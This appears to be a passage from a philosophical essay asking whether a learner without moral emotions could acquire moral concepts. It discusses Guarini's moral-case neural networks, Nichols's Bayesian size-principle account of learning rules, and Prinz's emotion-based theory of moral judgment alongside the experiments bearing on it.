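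Tsu offers the word "jade" as a counterexample to the supposed platitude. It applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition, yet people use the word consistently. The example shows that a word need not pick out a single natural kind, but it does not show how people could learn a word for endlessly many unlike things. A jeweller has only two minerals to learn and can use "jadeite or nephrite" to classify the next stone. Tsu calls a disjunction like this trivial because it would not give us a moral principle. But the detached learner is not looking for a principle, and a short disjunction would serve her well.

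Tsu's remark about similarity is a greater problem for the learner. He observes that jadeite and nephrite are alike by some standards and unlike by others, so we cannot say whether right acts resemble one another until we have chosen a standard. Similarly, any finite set of moral examples fits many patterns, as did the sums that the pupil Jones had done correctly, and people who settle on the same pattern presumably do so because they find the same things alike. Some acts may seem alike to them partly because the acts arouse the same feeling. A person who knows what humiliation is like may find that a joke about somebody's poverty resembles a slap, whereas the learner sees a remark and a blow. The success of ordinary speakers is evidence that creatures like them can find a pattern, but not that someone with a different sense of similarity could find it from the same examples. She may need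 many more examples, or she may need people to tell her what the joke and the slap have in common.

### Guarini's networks

Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. During training, a procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the program's outputs match the labels on a set of examples, without anyone writing a rule for classifying them.

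The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried this with moral cases. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes an early version that he trained on 22 cases. One, in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, was labeled "permissible", while another, in which Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, was labeled "not permissible".

In later work Guarini trained a network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Each case involved Jack and Jill, an act of killing or allowing to die, and phrases drawn from six motives and eight consequences. The network received each case one phrase at a time. It had eight input units, 24 hidden units between input and output, and 24 further units that stored the previous hidden values, so that earlier phrases could affect how it processed later ones. Its single output unit was meant to give 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible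 one. Training went much better when Guarini supplied a label after each part of a case instead of only at the end.

Guarini's network applied its training to new combinations. He trained it on four cases, labelled impermissible, in which killing someone freed the killer from an imposed burden, and it classified all 33 test cases of that sort as impermissible. He also trained it on four cases in which allowing someone to die brought the same freedom, and it classified all 33 test cases of that sort as permissible. It classified the bare statement that Jack kills Jill as impermissible, though he had never trained it on that statement. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input and kept the freedom from a burden, the output was "permissible".

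Guarini then treated each case's 24 hidden-unit values as a point in 24-dimensional space and measured its distance from the average permissible case and the average impermissible case. One case of killing to escape an imposed burden lay closer to the average permissible case, although the network's output for it was "impermissible". He compared this with Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. Thomson imagines that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months, and she argues that abortion after rape resembles disconnecting yourself. People can see the resemblance even if they still judge the two cases differently.

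Guarini concluded that the network was best understood in terms of contributory standards. A contributory standard, in the weak sense he used, specifies that a feature such as killing counts in one direction, though its weight may vary from case to case. On the rival interpretation, killing to escape a burden affects the result only as an indivisible whole. Guarini argued that this would not explain why adding either feature moved cases in a regular direction. The network therefore seemed to him to count against Dancy's more radical position.

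Guarini's network was a tiny program from an earlier period of research, and it is used here to illustrate the argument. It had no feelings, and it learned from a few labelled cases to classify many unlabelled ones. But Guarini had already done much of the detached learner's work. He had divided each situation into an agent, an act, a motive and a consequence, and some of his phrases, such as those about innocent people, were not morally neutral. The learner has to notice for herself that revenge is relevant and the colour of Jack's coat is not. The regular directions that Guarini found may also reflect how he labelled the cases. If he had included games of bluff and labelled some lies as good moves, a network might have learned to reverse the effect of lying.

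The network also supports Dancy less than he hoped, whatever its hidden units contain. It has fewer than a thousand connections, and after training their strengths determine an output for every case it can be given. If such a network classified all acts correctly, its connections would amount to a finite natural pattern, even though nobody could extract a moral rule from them. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to use in conscious reasoning. A rule that filled a thousand volumes would be no use to someone deciding whether to keep a promise, but a sufficiently powerful computer might apply it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could still be right that there is a pattern in what good judges say, even if Dancy is right that those judges do not consult principles.

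### Applying the word and meaning the same by it

Suppose that there is a pattern in the acts that really are wrong, and that the detached learner can find patterns, perhaps by testing candidate rules against what she observes. Her examples are her neighbours' verdicts, which may include mistakes. If the mistakes are rare and scattered, she can discount them. But if the whole town has condemned marriages between people of different religions for generations, she will take that condemnation for part of the pattern. To correct this mistake, she would have to notice that the condemnation fits badly with other things the townspeople accept, such as that adults may choose whom to marry when nobody is harmed. She would therefore have to compare the townspeople's beliefs with one another, which does not obviously require feeling.

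Suppose she succeeds in this too, and sorts every act correctly. She could call the pattern "zug" and say that theft is zug. Her word would apply to the same acts as "wrong", but by Sinclair's test it could still express a different concept. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, notes a related limit of his network, which could not represent or offer reasons. The learner, however, can say which features make an act zug. A moral functionalist would ask what else she does with the word. If she accepts that people ought not to do what is zug, and that they owe an apology when they have done it, "zug" has much of the role in her thinking that "wrong" has in her neighbours'. If she knows only that her neighbours accept these things about "wrong", she can pick out every wrong act without judging any of them to be wrong.

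## How a learner could infer moral rules from what people say and do

The philosopher Shaun Nichols has a detailed answer to Garfield's question of how anyone could learn a moral pattern too complex to state. He thinks children infer moral rules from a few examples, using the kind of statistical reasoning that also helps them learn what words mean. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) offered this account in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* as an alternative both to the view that emotions produce our finer moral distinctions and to the view that we are born with a moral grammar. Nichols extended it to several more features of moral rules in *Rational Rules* (2021). If he is right, the detached learner could do much of what a child does to learn moral rules.

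### Bayes' rule and the size principle

The account treats a learner as someone who weighs rival hypotheses about what a rule covers. She starts with some confidence in each hypothesis, called its prior probability, and revises it by Bayes' rule as examples come in. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, write the rule as follows:

p(h | D) = p(D | h) p(h) / Σ p(D | h′) p(h′)

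Here h is a hypothesis and D is the set of examples. The term p(D | h), called the likelihood, is the probability of getting those examples if h is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses the learner is considering, so that her final probabilities add up to 1. For the likelihood they use this formula:

p(D | h) = [1 / size(h)]ⁿ

The size of a hypothesis is the number of cases it covers, and n is the number of examples. The formula assumes that each example is picked at random from the cases the rule covers. A given case is more likely to be picked from a small set than from a large one, so each example that fits both a narrow and a broad hypothesis makes the narrow one more probable relative to the broad one, an effect called the size principle.

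Suppose the detached learner goes to live with a band of hunters. She has read the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers, and she wonders whether her hosts think the same. She classifies thefts by what is stolen (food, tools, clothes or jewellery) and by the victim's group (the band or either of two nearby villages). A broad rule against stealing from anyone covers all 12 kinds of theft, and a narrow rule against stealing from the band covers 4. At first she thinks the broad rule is three times as likely as the narrow one, because people at home condemned all theft. Then she hears her hosts condemn three thefts from members of the band, one of food, one of tools and one of clothes.

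If the narrow rule is true, the probability of these three examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. If the broad rule is true, it is (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728. The examples are therefore 27 times as likely under the narrow rule. She started with odds of 3 to 1 for the broad rule, so the odds are now 9 to 1 for the narrow rule, and she should be 90 per cent confident that the rule protects only the band. If one of her hosts then condemns a man for robbing a village, she must drop the narrow rule, unless she allows that this host may disagree with the others.

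No step in the calculation involves a feeling. The learner has to recognise a theft, notice who the victim was and understand that her hosts are condemning the thief. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the same reasoning with a friend on the telephone who picks a die at random from several with between 6 and 10 sides. The friend rolls it 12 times and gets a number below 6 each time. The die is then about 460 times as likely to have six sides as ten.

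The result depends on how the examples reached the learner. Suppose her hosts choose their examples from everything they condemn. If that included stealing from villagers, it would be a suspicious coincidence that no villager was ever the victim. But if the band has been camping far from the villages, nobody may have had a chance to rob a villager. She would then hear only about thefts within the band whichever rule was true, and she couldn't learn from the three examples whether the rule covers villagers.

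Her conclusion also depends on which rules she takes seriously. A rule against stealing food, tools and clothes from the band, but nothing else, covers three kinds of act, while the narrow rule covers four. It therefore fits her three examples better, by (4/3)³, or about 2.4 to 1. If she gave every conceivable rule the same prior probability, she would always end up with one that covers exactly the cases she has met. The psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, whom Partington and colleagues quote, call this "a hypothesis that calls for no generalization at all". To avoid choosing such a rule, she must already think that people are unlikely to have it, because Bayes' rule governs how she revises her prior probabilities but does not supply them.

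### Doing and allowing

Nichols applies the size principle to the difference between doing something and allowing it. A rule against breaking promises normally forbids people to break their own promises but does not require them to stop others from breaking theirs. Nichols calls this kind of rule act-based. A consequence-based rule would require everyone to minimize the total number of broken promises. A person's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises, so the act-based rule is narrower. A child who hears adults condemn people for breaking their promises, but never for failing to stop others from breaking theirs, has reason to infer that the rule is act-based.

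A learner can use the same reasoning to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. In May's example, one pupil makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, while another sets off the fire alarm and makes a classmate cry as a side effect. Both foresee the tears, but only the first pupil intends them. If adults condemn children only for upsetting others on purpose, a learner should infer a rule against doing it on purpose.

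In the experiments by Nichols and his colleagues, people read examples of rule violations and then judged new cases. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) reports that participants who saw only examples of somebody causing a certain kind of outcome applied the rule to other actions that caused such outcomes, but not to people who let such an outcome happen.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that people inferred an act-based rule from a single example. The size principle alone would not predict this. In the hunters case, one example would have favoured the narrow rule by only 3 to 1, and the prior odds would have cancelled that out. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have formed what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles,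 each containing a single colour, will guess the colour of a new bag from one marble. Similarly, people who have learned many rules, most of them act-based, will expect the next one to be act-based too. When Ayars and Nichols first taught participants three consequence-based rules, the participants' expectations about a new rule changed. This counts against the view that the expectation is innate and fixed, though experience could also adjust an innate expectation.

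Nichols's account also requires children to hear the right kind of examples. He drew on a collection of recorded conversations with children, and May reports that the adults in it often talked only about what the child should or should not do. Jennifer Wright and Karen Bartsch, whose analysis of such conversations Partington and colleagues cite, found that parents rarely gave young children explicit moral instruction, and that when they did, it was mostly "no!" or "don't!". This fits Nichols's view that children must work out for themselves how far a rule extends. It fits less well with his remark, which May quotes, that only "a sadistic parent" would train a child by reward and punishment instead of telling the child the rule, because a parent who shouts "Don't!" has not stated a rule.

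The recordings may also be weaker evidence for the size principle than they appear. Parents shout at a child they see hitting its brother, but they may not notice another child who stood by and could have prevented it. If so, the child would rarely hear complaints about allowing harm even if its parents thought it wrong, just as the learner would hear nothing about stealing from villages that nobody visits. The child's inference may be natural but less well supported than Nichols's formula implies.

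May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or unintended effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. The detached learner should learn this easily, because people constantly complain about such things. She would also have to decide about acts that nobody mentions. Nichols thinks people come to believe that whatever the rules do not forbid is allowed, and that they can learn this from how others teach. If a helpful teacher lists only what a pupil may not do, the pupil can reasonably infer that the rest is permitted.

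### Ribbons and hats on an island

Partington and colleagues tested how closely people follow the size principle. They told 480 adults about an island where two groups of cartoon characters live, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that picked out four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, each with the words "This is against the rule." They then judged whether other ribbon wearers were breaking the rule. The group that supplied the four examples made up 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the islanders, depending on the condition, and in a further condition the island had only one group. The smaller the group, the less likely it is that all four examples would come from it by chance, and the more a learner should suspect that the rule applies only to that group.

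The researchers also gave the task to 120 children aged five to eight, using only the 20 and 80 per cent groups. The table compares how often people extended the rule to the other group with what a Bayesian learner would do if it began with no preference between the two rules.

| Size of the group that supplied the examples | Bayesian learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
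| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults' judgments moved in the direction the size principle predicts. Seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to one group in 33 per cent of usable trials when the group was a small minority and in 18 per cent when it was a large majority. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions.

People of all ages extended the rule much more often than the model predicted, and Partington and colleagues suggest that they start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone. But no single bias fits the adult figures, at least if we treat the share of judgments as a degree of confidence. To end at 28 per cent in the first condition, a Bayesian learner would have to start with odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of a rule for everyone. The starting odds would have to be about 10 to 1 in the second condition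 and about 2 to 1 in the third. Perhaps the participants started with widely different biases, or some paid little attention to the sizes of the groups. The adults were sensitive to the evidence, but much less so than the formula requires. Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, also think it far from settled whether the size principle is anything like a law of human generalisation.

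This matters less for the detached learner than for Nichols, because he wants to explain how ordinary people learn, while she can reason as carefully as she likes. The experiment is also encouraging for her because participants learned something about who was breaking the rule, though presumably none of them felt guilt or anger about ribbons.

### Learning from agreement

A learner also has to find out whether a moral claim holds everywhere or only in a particular society. People tend to think "Stealing is wrong" holds everywhere, but may think "Don't marry your cousin" holds only by some societies' standards. May reports that Nichols compares this with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month. The child may assume this is true everywhere until people in a film call July a summer month. The child could then make sense of the disagreement by supposing that each side is right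 about its own hemisphere.

Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that people can use agreement about a moral claim in the same way. Earlier research found that people were more inclined to regard a claim as universally true if they thought most others accepted it. Ayars and Nichols's experiments indicate that people infer that a claim is universally true from how many others accept it. People are more likely to treat a claim as universally true if they hear that the vast majority accept it than if they hear that a bare majority do.

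Some invented numbers show why this could be reasonable. Suppose that each person has a 90 per cent chance of being right about a universal truth, and that people split evenly over a claim that is true only by some standards. If nine people in a group of ten accept a claim, that is about 40 times as likely if the claim is universal as if it is relative. If only five accept it, that is about 165 times as likely if the claim is relative. The detached learner could make this inference by counting opinions, but she should check that people formed them separately. If all ten learned theirs from the same preacher, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion.

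Research on children fits this account fairly well. Heiphetz and Young (2016) describe a study in which preschoolers and children in early elementary school were as likely to say that only one side could be right in a moral disagreement as in a factual one. Adults give more varied answers. Children might at first treat moral claims as universal, then change their minds about some of them as they meet people who disagree, although many other changes between childhood and adulthood could also explain the difference.

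Moss and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation of why adults' answers vary, with evidence that people use these answers to signal how tolerant they are. People can show that they won't tolerate disagreement over an issue by saying that only one side can be right, or that they will by saying that it depends on one's perspective. They may be more willing to appear intolerant when nearly everyone agrees with them, which could explain some of the effect of consensus. The detached learner could still use consensus to predict which claims people will call universally true, but she would be mistaken to conclude that they had worked this out from the evidence.

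### Exceptions and competing interests

A learner who knows the scope of every rule still does not know how to judge Anna, who broke one rule to follow another. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) argue that children cannot learn case by case how to trade off different people's interests, because they will meet situations that neither they nor anyone they know has experienced. Children must therefore have abstract principles, which may carry different weights. A Bayesian learner can estimate these weights too. Each time her neighbours forgive a broken promise, she learns a little about how much they care about promises compared with whatever else was at stake.

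Levine and colleagues (2024) propose that people sometimes imagine a negotiation among those affected, a "virtual bargain", to decide whether someone may break a rule. If Anna's friend and the injured stranger could have discussed the matter beforehand, the friend would surely have agreed to wait. The preprint *What do moral rules mean?* extends this idea to the meaning of rules and builds it into a computational model. On this theory, a rule such as "No walking on the grass" summarises an agreement that rational people would reach, so hearers understand much more than its literal meaning, presumably including that someone may run across the grass to help an injured child.

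If these researchers are right, the detached learner has a better way to handle new exceptions than memorizing old ones. She needs to know what each person wants and how much each would give up, and she can learn much of this by asking. May suggests, however, that people learn some exceptions from their own reactions. They notice that others go unpunished for white lies, and that they feel little hurt or betrayal when somebody tells them one. If the learner would not feel betrayed by any lie, she has to rely on other people to tell her which lies hurt them.

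### Whether the principles are innate

Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail have argued that some moral principles are innate. According to Phelan's review, Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) defends John Rawls's suggestion that we could usefully model moral thinking on Noam Chomsky's account of language. Chomsky held that children know more about grammar than they could have learned from the sentences they hear, so they must be born with some of that knowledge. The moral version of the argument begins with the fine distinctions that people draw, for instance between reasonable and unreasonable risks, or between harm that someone intends and harm they only foresee. Adults hardly ever teach children these distinctions, yet children have a subtle understanding of rules by the age of three. Nativists conclude that children must be born with some of the principles.

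Nichols agrees that the distinctions are subtle and that adults seldom state them, but he denies that children have too little evidence to learn them. By the size principle, a few examples that all fall on one side of a distinction are evidence that the rule covers only that side, even if nobody says so.

Nativists can answer that Nichols has shown only how children might learn such rules, and that children probably do not learn them that way. A child also cannot favour a rule about intended harm over one about foreseen harm unless it can already tell the two apart. The experiments also used very simple rules. Ordinary morality includes excuses such as duress, provocation and honest mistake. It also includes a duty to rescue, which requires people to compare what someone did with what else she could have done. To defend his view fully, Nichols would have to show that children hear enough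 to learn these as well. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes the opposite criticism, that research on moral learning still has a nativist bias.

This dispute matters less for the detached learner than one might expect. The innate principles Mikhail describes are like rules of grammar, which people can know without any particular emotion. If humans are born with such principles, she may have been born with them too. She would be at a disadvantage only if whatever left her without moral feelings also left her without the principles.

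### The earlier account in "Sentimental Rules"

Nichols had earlier given feeling a larger role. According to Levy's review, his book *Sentimental Rules* (2004) grew out of research into how children and adults respond emotionally to moral, conventional and disgusting transgressions. Nichols started from the moral/conventional distinction, which separates acts that people think are wrong whatever any authority says from acts that they think are wrong only because a rule forbids them. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would then be fine. Nichols proposed that people know rules against both, but that their distress at others' suffering gives the rule against hitting its special standing.

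He supported this with cases that are disgusting but harmless. In one of them, a dinner guest spits into his glass of water before drinking it. People tended to say that this would be wrong even if the host had permitted it, much as they do about hitting. Since the guest had hurt nobody, Nichols concluded that a strong feeling about what a rule forbids can set the rule apart from mere convention. (Psychologists have also tested the distinction in people with psychopathy.)

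On this account, the detached learner could know exactly what the rules against hitting and against wearing pyjamas to school cover, but she would not find one more serious than the other. She could still correctly tell which rules her neighbours treat as special. She would notice that people everywhere condemn hitting while schools differ about clothes, and that a teacher's permission changes what people say about pyjamas but not what they say about hitting.

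According to May, Nichols still holds that emotions are essential for normal moral cognition in humans. The two books are compatible if statistical learning explains what the rules cover and feeling explains why some of them seem more serious. But he no longer relies on natural emotions to explain why people follow moral rules. *Rational Rules*, according to its publisher's description, proposes that a basic way of representing a rule automatically motivates people to follow it, because humans are built to follow rules in general. If so, a learner who felt no motivation to obey a moral rule would have to represent it in some other way, perhaps only as a fact about what her neighbours do.

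May gives an example in which feeling might also have helped people correct a rule. Americans of many ages, ethnic groups and religious denominations became more accepting of gay people within a few decades, so younger people replacing older ones can explain only a small part of the change. He thinks many people already loved a child, friend or colleague who then came out as gay, and could not reconcile that love with their condemnation of gay relationships. A detached learner could notice this inconsistency, but it is less clear why she would expect them to give up the condemnation rather than the love, unless she had learned how much such attachments matter to people.

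### Starting with the idea of a rule

In all these models, the learner already has the idea of a rule or prohibition. The participants on the imaginary island heard "This is against the rule" and had to work out who was breaking it, but they already knew what breaking a rule meant. Nichols's theory explains how someone who already has the concepts of wrong, agent, intention and cause could learn which acts count as wrong. It does not explain how people first acquire those concepts.

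Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, had to make the same assumption for their computer program, which learns norms from English sentences. The program records how common a behaviour is separately from whether it is allowed, so it can represent cheating as both frequent and impermissible. But Olson and Forbus supplied the categories "obligatory", "optional" and "impermissible" in advance. They also chose a mathematical theory of evidence other than Bayes', partly because they were unsure where prior probabilities for norms would come from. In one example, a child visiting a restaurant for the first time sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. The first child can infer that this is not forbidden, but cannot tell whether it is optional or required. The theory they chose lets a learner assign confidence to "optional or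 required" as a whole without dividing it between the two.

People may learn even the idea of a rule from one another. In later work Heyes argues that people's actions pass on rules to the next generation and also create the mental processes it needs to grasp rules. If she is right, the detached learner might acquire the idea of a rule the same way everyone else does.

While living with the hunters, the learner might have been comparing hypotheses about what her hosts forbid or about what is wrong. As long as she trusts her hosts' judgment, the probabilities are the same either way. The participants in the island experiment needed only the first kind of hypothesis. They could say that a Glerk in a ribbon was breaking the rule without thinking there was anything wrong with ribbons. Likewise, the learner can become 90 per cent confident that her hosts' rule protects only the band without having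 any view of her own about theft. Hearing them condemn a hundred more thefts, all from members of the band, would make her more confident about the rule but would not give her such a view.

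## The view that the concept of wrong is made of emotion

If the philosopher Jesse Prinz is right, the detached learner needs a feeling before she can have her own view about theft. In *The Emotional Basis of Moral Judgments* (2006) and *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), he argued that to believe an act is wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it. Someone with this sentiment tends to feel anger, contempt or disgust when others do the act, and guilt or shame when he does it himself.

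Prinz holds that feelings are part of moral thoughts, not only that moral thoughts arouse them. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, quote his comparison with the thought that cherries are red. Someone may have that thought by picturing cherries in a particular shade, without thinking of the word "red". Similarly, Prinz holds, someone may think that stealing is wrong by imagining a theft and feeling angry or guilty about it, so that the emotion has the same role in the thought as the word "wrong" has in the sentence.

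People often condemn things calmly. Edward Royzman and colleagues raised this objection to Nichols's earlier theory, pointing out that people regard tax evasion as immoral though it seldom arouses strong feelings. The objection is weaker against Prinz's theory, because a sentiment is a disposition, which people can have while feeling nothing. The detached learner lacks even the disposition. If Prinz is right, more evidence will not help her, and she could sort every act correctly without believing any of them was wrong.

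### Every fact about killing except the emotional ones

Prinz asks us to imagine someone who knows every non-emotional fact about killing. She knows, for example, that it reduces total happiness and that nobody could consistently want everyone to kill whenever it suited them. Prinz thinks she could know all this and still not believe that killing is wrong. Someone else may never have considered these facts, but the thought of killing horrifies him and he would feel terrible guilt if he did it. We would readily say that he believes killing is wrong.

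Suppose the first person nevertheless says "Killing is wrong". Prinz compares an unfeeling speaker like her with an anthropologist who has studied a society of headhunters. The anthropologist can accurately state which killings are right and wrong by the headhunters' standards, but she is reporting their morality without holding it. Prinz thinks the unfeeling speaker is likewise reporting our morality, which would make hers an inverted-commas use of "wrong".

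The example of killing makes a good case that someone can know what moral theories say about an act without condemning it. It is less successful in showing that the missing element is an emotion. A moral realist thinks that the wrongness of killing is itself a non-emotional fact. If the imagined person knows every non-emotional fact, then on the realist's view she knows, and so believes, that killing is wrong. If Prinz excludes that fact from what she knows, the realist will say that she lacks knowledge rather than a feeling.

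The comparison with the anthropologist fits some unfeeling speakers better than others. If we ask the anthropologist whether headhunting is really right, she will say no, because she has moral views of her own besides the ones she reports. If the detached learner would call killing fine as soon as the town approved of it, Prinz's description fits her. But she might still call it wrong because the victims would lose just as much, and then she would not be reporting what the town thinks. Prinz would have to explain why her verdict is not a moral judgment either. He could not just point out that she feels nothing, since whether a moral judgment needs feeling is the point in dispute.

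### Accompanying, influencing, producing

Besides imagined cases, Prinz cited experiments and evidence about people diagnosed with psychopathy, which bear on several claims. Emotions might merely accompany moral judgments. They might influence them, so that an angry person judges more harshly. They might be sufficient for moral judgment, so that nobody could have certain emotions without judging something wrong. The last possibility, and the only one that would exclude the detached learner, is that emotions are necessary, so that nobody could make a moral judgment without them.

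There is good evidence that emotions accompany moral judgments. In one study that Avramova and Inbar describe, people made similar facial movements when they drank something unpleasant, looked at pictures of contaminants and received an unfair offer in a game about dividing money. Other studies found that violations of fairness and purity produced expressions of disgust, while harm to others produced expressions of anger. Rationalists never denied that people have such feelings. Eggers notes that Clarke and Price accepted that moral judgments give rise to them. If I first judge that a man has cheated my sister and then grow angry with him, my anger accompanies the judgment but is not part of it.

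To support the claim that emotion is sufficient for moral judgment, Prinz cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding". Haidt and his colleagues told American students about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who have sex using two forms of contraception. Many students called this wrong and did not change their minds after an interviewer rejected each reason they gave. Some eventually said they just knew it was wrong. Prinz concluded that people can make moral judgments based on emotion alone, without supporting reasons.

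Eggers doubts that the students had run out of reasons. In one interview, a student objected that the couple might have a deformed child. The interviewer replied that the contraception ruled this out, and the student answered that the safest sex was abstinence. Eggers suggests that the student still thought even a tiny risk was too great for siblings, and looked for another argument only because the interviewer would not accept this one. Other students may have felt tricked and stuck to their answer out of embarrassment or defiance. He proposes having a different interviewer question the same people later to see whether they have changed their minds. He reports that later studies found true dumbfounding to be rare.

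The interviews would not show that emotion is enough for moral judgment even if every student had been dumbfounded. Haidt's team asked students whether Mark and Julie had done anything wrong, and counted only their answers as moral judgments. A student might have felt disgusted by the story but formed no moral opinion until asked. Eggers thinks Prinz ends up defending only the weaker claim that emotions can alter moral judgments in combination with other causes, which is the same as the claim about influence.

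### Disgust in the laboratory

In the best-known experiment on influence, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized people and told them they would feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. The participants then read short stories about acts such as bribery, shoplifting and theft, and judged the acts more harshly when the story contained the word. One story described only an innocent act, a student council member choosing meeting topics that would stimulate discussion. Avramova and Inbar call this experiment arguably the strongest evidence that emotion can turn an innocent act into a moral offence.

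The effect in the council story was modest, however. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of wrongness was about 3 without the word and about 14 with it, and most people who felt disgust still thought that the student had done little or nothing wrong. This was also a single story, and Avramova and Inbar conclude that there is still very limited evidence that emotions make innocent acts seem wrong.

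Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008) tried more ordinary ways of making people feel disgusted. In one experiment, participants answered moral questions at either a clean desk or a dirty, sticky one with a chewed pen and a bin overflowing with greasy pizza boxes and used tissues. Other experiments used a bad smell and a disgusting film. The researchers reported that disgust made people's verdicts more severe, especially among participants who paid close attention to their own bodily reactions. Prinz himself, with Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik (2011), gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink before asking them to judge moral offences. The bitter drink was associated with harsher verdicts, but only among political conservatives.

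These findings have not held up well. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined the results of 50 published and unpublished studies. On average, disgust raised the severity of moral judgments by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. The estimate fell to −0.01, or no effect, when they corrected for successful experiments being published more often than failed ones. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with drinks in 11 samples totaling 1,137 people and again found no reliable effect, overall or among conservatives.

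Avramova and Inbar describe an experiment on another emotion, anger, by Julie Goldberg and colleagues (1999). Participants watched a video of a man beating up a helpless teenager, then judged unrelated cases of carelessness that had injured someone. When they believed that the attacker had escaped punishment, their anger at him led them to want harsher punishments in the unrelated cases. Their anger made no difference to these later verdicts when they believed that he had been punished. So anger may well influence judgment, but whether it did here seems to have depended on whether participants believed justice had been done.

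Other results don't show a simple pattern either. Some psychologists think people refuse to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others because the idea upsets them. If so, cheering people up should make them more willing, and people who had just watched a funny film were more likely to accept pushing him. But people who felt elevation, the uplifting feeling of seeing someone behave admirably, were less likely to accept sacrificing one person for several.

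### Why influence does not show what a concept contains

Even if the original disgust experiments had been right, and dirty desks did make people judge more severely, it would not follow that disgust is part of the concept of wrong. Eggers points out that emotions influence ordinary beliefs too. Fear can make a passenger think a plane is more likely to crash, but nobody concludes that the concept of likelihood contains fear.

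Another reason against Prinz's reading of the experiments is that a woman who learns that the smell in the room made her condemn a student for choosing discussion topics would presumably take back what she said. As Jones argued about hypnotically induced disgust, we expect this of a competent speaker. She treats the disgust as interference with her judgment. A learner who could not feel disgust would avoid that interference, and it would be odd to count this against her.

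Prinz could reply with his own comparison to colour. Under a red lamp, a white wall looks red. A visitor who learns about the lamp will stop calling the wall red because he has learned that conditions were bad for judging colours, but his concept of red may still depend on the experience of red. Likewise, the woman in the smelly room may have learned only that conditions were bad for moral judgment, and the emotions she has in better conditions may still be what her moral concept is made of. This reply seems fair, but it means that the experiments cannot decide between Prinz and a rationalist, since both can explain why a smell might change a verdict and why people would withdraw the verdict afterwards.

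### From "necessary and sufficient" to "constituted by"

Eggers reconstructs Prinz as arguing that emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, and that moral judgments must therefore consist of emotions. Eggers objects to both the evidence and the inference. The conclusion does not follow when "sufficient" means only "able to alter", just as a photograph is not made of light even though a camera needs light to take it and more light changes it.

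Prinz argues that the conclusion is the best explanation of the evidence, not that the evidence entails it. Eggers thinks it explains the evidence badly. Prinz's own experiments with Angelika Seidel suggested that disgust makes crimes against nature seem worse, anger makes crimes against persons seem worse, and happiness makes good acts seem better. If moral judgments consist of the emotions that affect them, some would consist of disgust, others of anger and others of happiness. We would then need to explain why all of these count as moral judgments when disgust at sour milk does not.

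Prinz's notion of a sentiment offers a partial answer. Different emotions count as moral when they belong to a disposition to blame oneself as well as others. Someone disgusted by sour milk does not normally feel guilty about having drunk it. However, this disposition is more complicated than anything the experiments tested, since a pang that hypnosis causes at an ordinary word is not a disposition to blame anyone.

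Eggers also objects that the experiments treat an emotion as a cause of the judgment, and a cause is distinct from its effect. Prinz might reply that induced disgust strengthens a second emotion, which is the judgment itself. This is possible, but the experiments don't show it, because the disgust could equally have strengthened a belief. Prinz's two bodies of evidence also concern different feelings. Researchers usually attribute the moral failings of people with psychopathy to a lack of empathy or compassion. The laboratory studies dealt with disgust, anger and happiness, and Prinz has argued elsewhere that moral judgment does not depend on empathy.

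Prinz's own descriptions sometimes fit his opponents' view. He writes that people use their emotions as information when they decide whether something is wrong, by noticing how strongly they feel. When someone reads a thermometer to decide whether it is cold, his belief that it is cold is separate from the reading. If feelings work like thermometer readings, moral judgments may be beliefs that people form by consulting their feelings. Eggers favours a view of this sort, on which a moral judgment is a belief about which overriding desires are justifiable.

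Hanno Sauer tries to give reason a larger role while still treating moral judgments as emotional. In *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (2017), he counts an emotional response as a moral judgment only if the person could endorse it on reflection when fully informed and rational. Eggers replies that people judging something for the first time could then never be sure whether they had made a moral judgment or only had a reaction. Sauer could also require them to believe that their reaction would survive reflection. But then, Eggers argues, that belief alone might be enough to make it a moral judgment, and we would no longer need to say that the judgment is an emotion.

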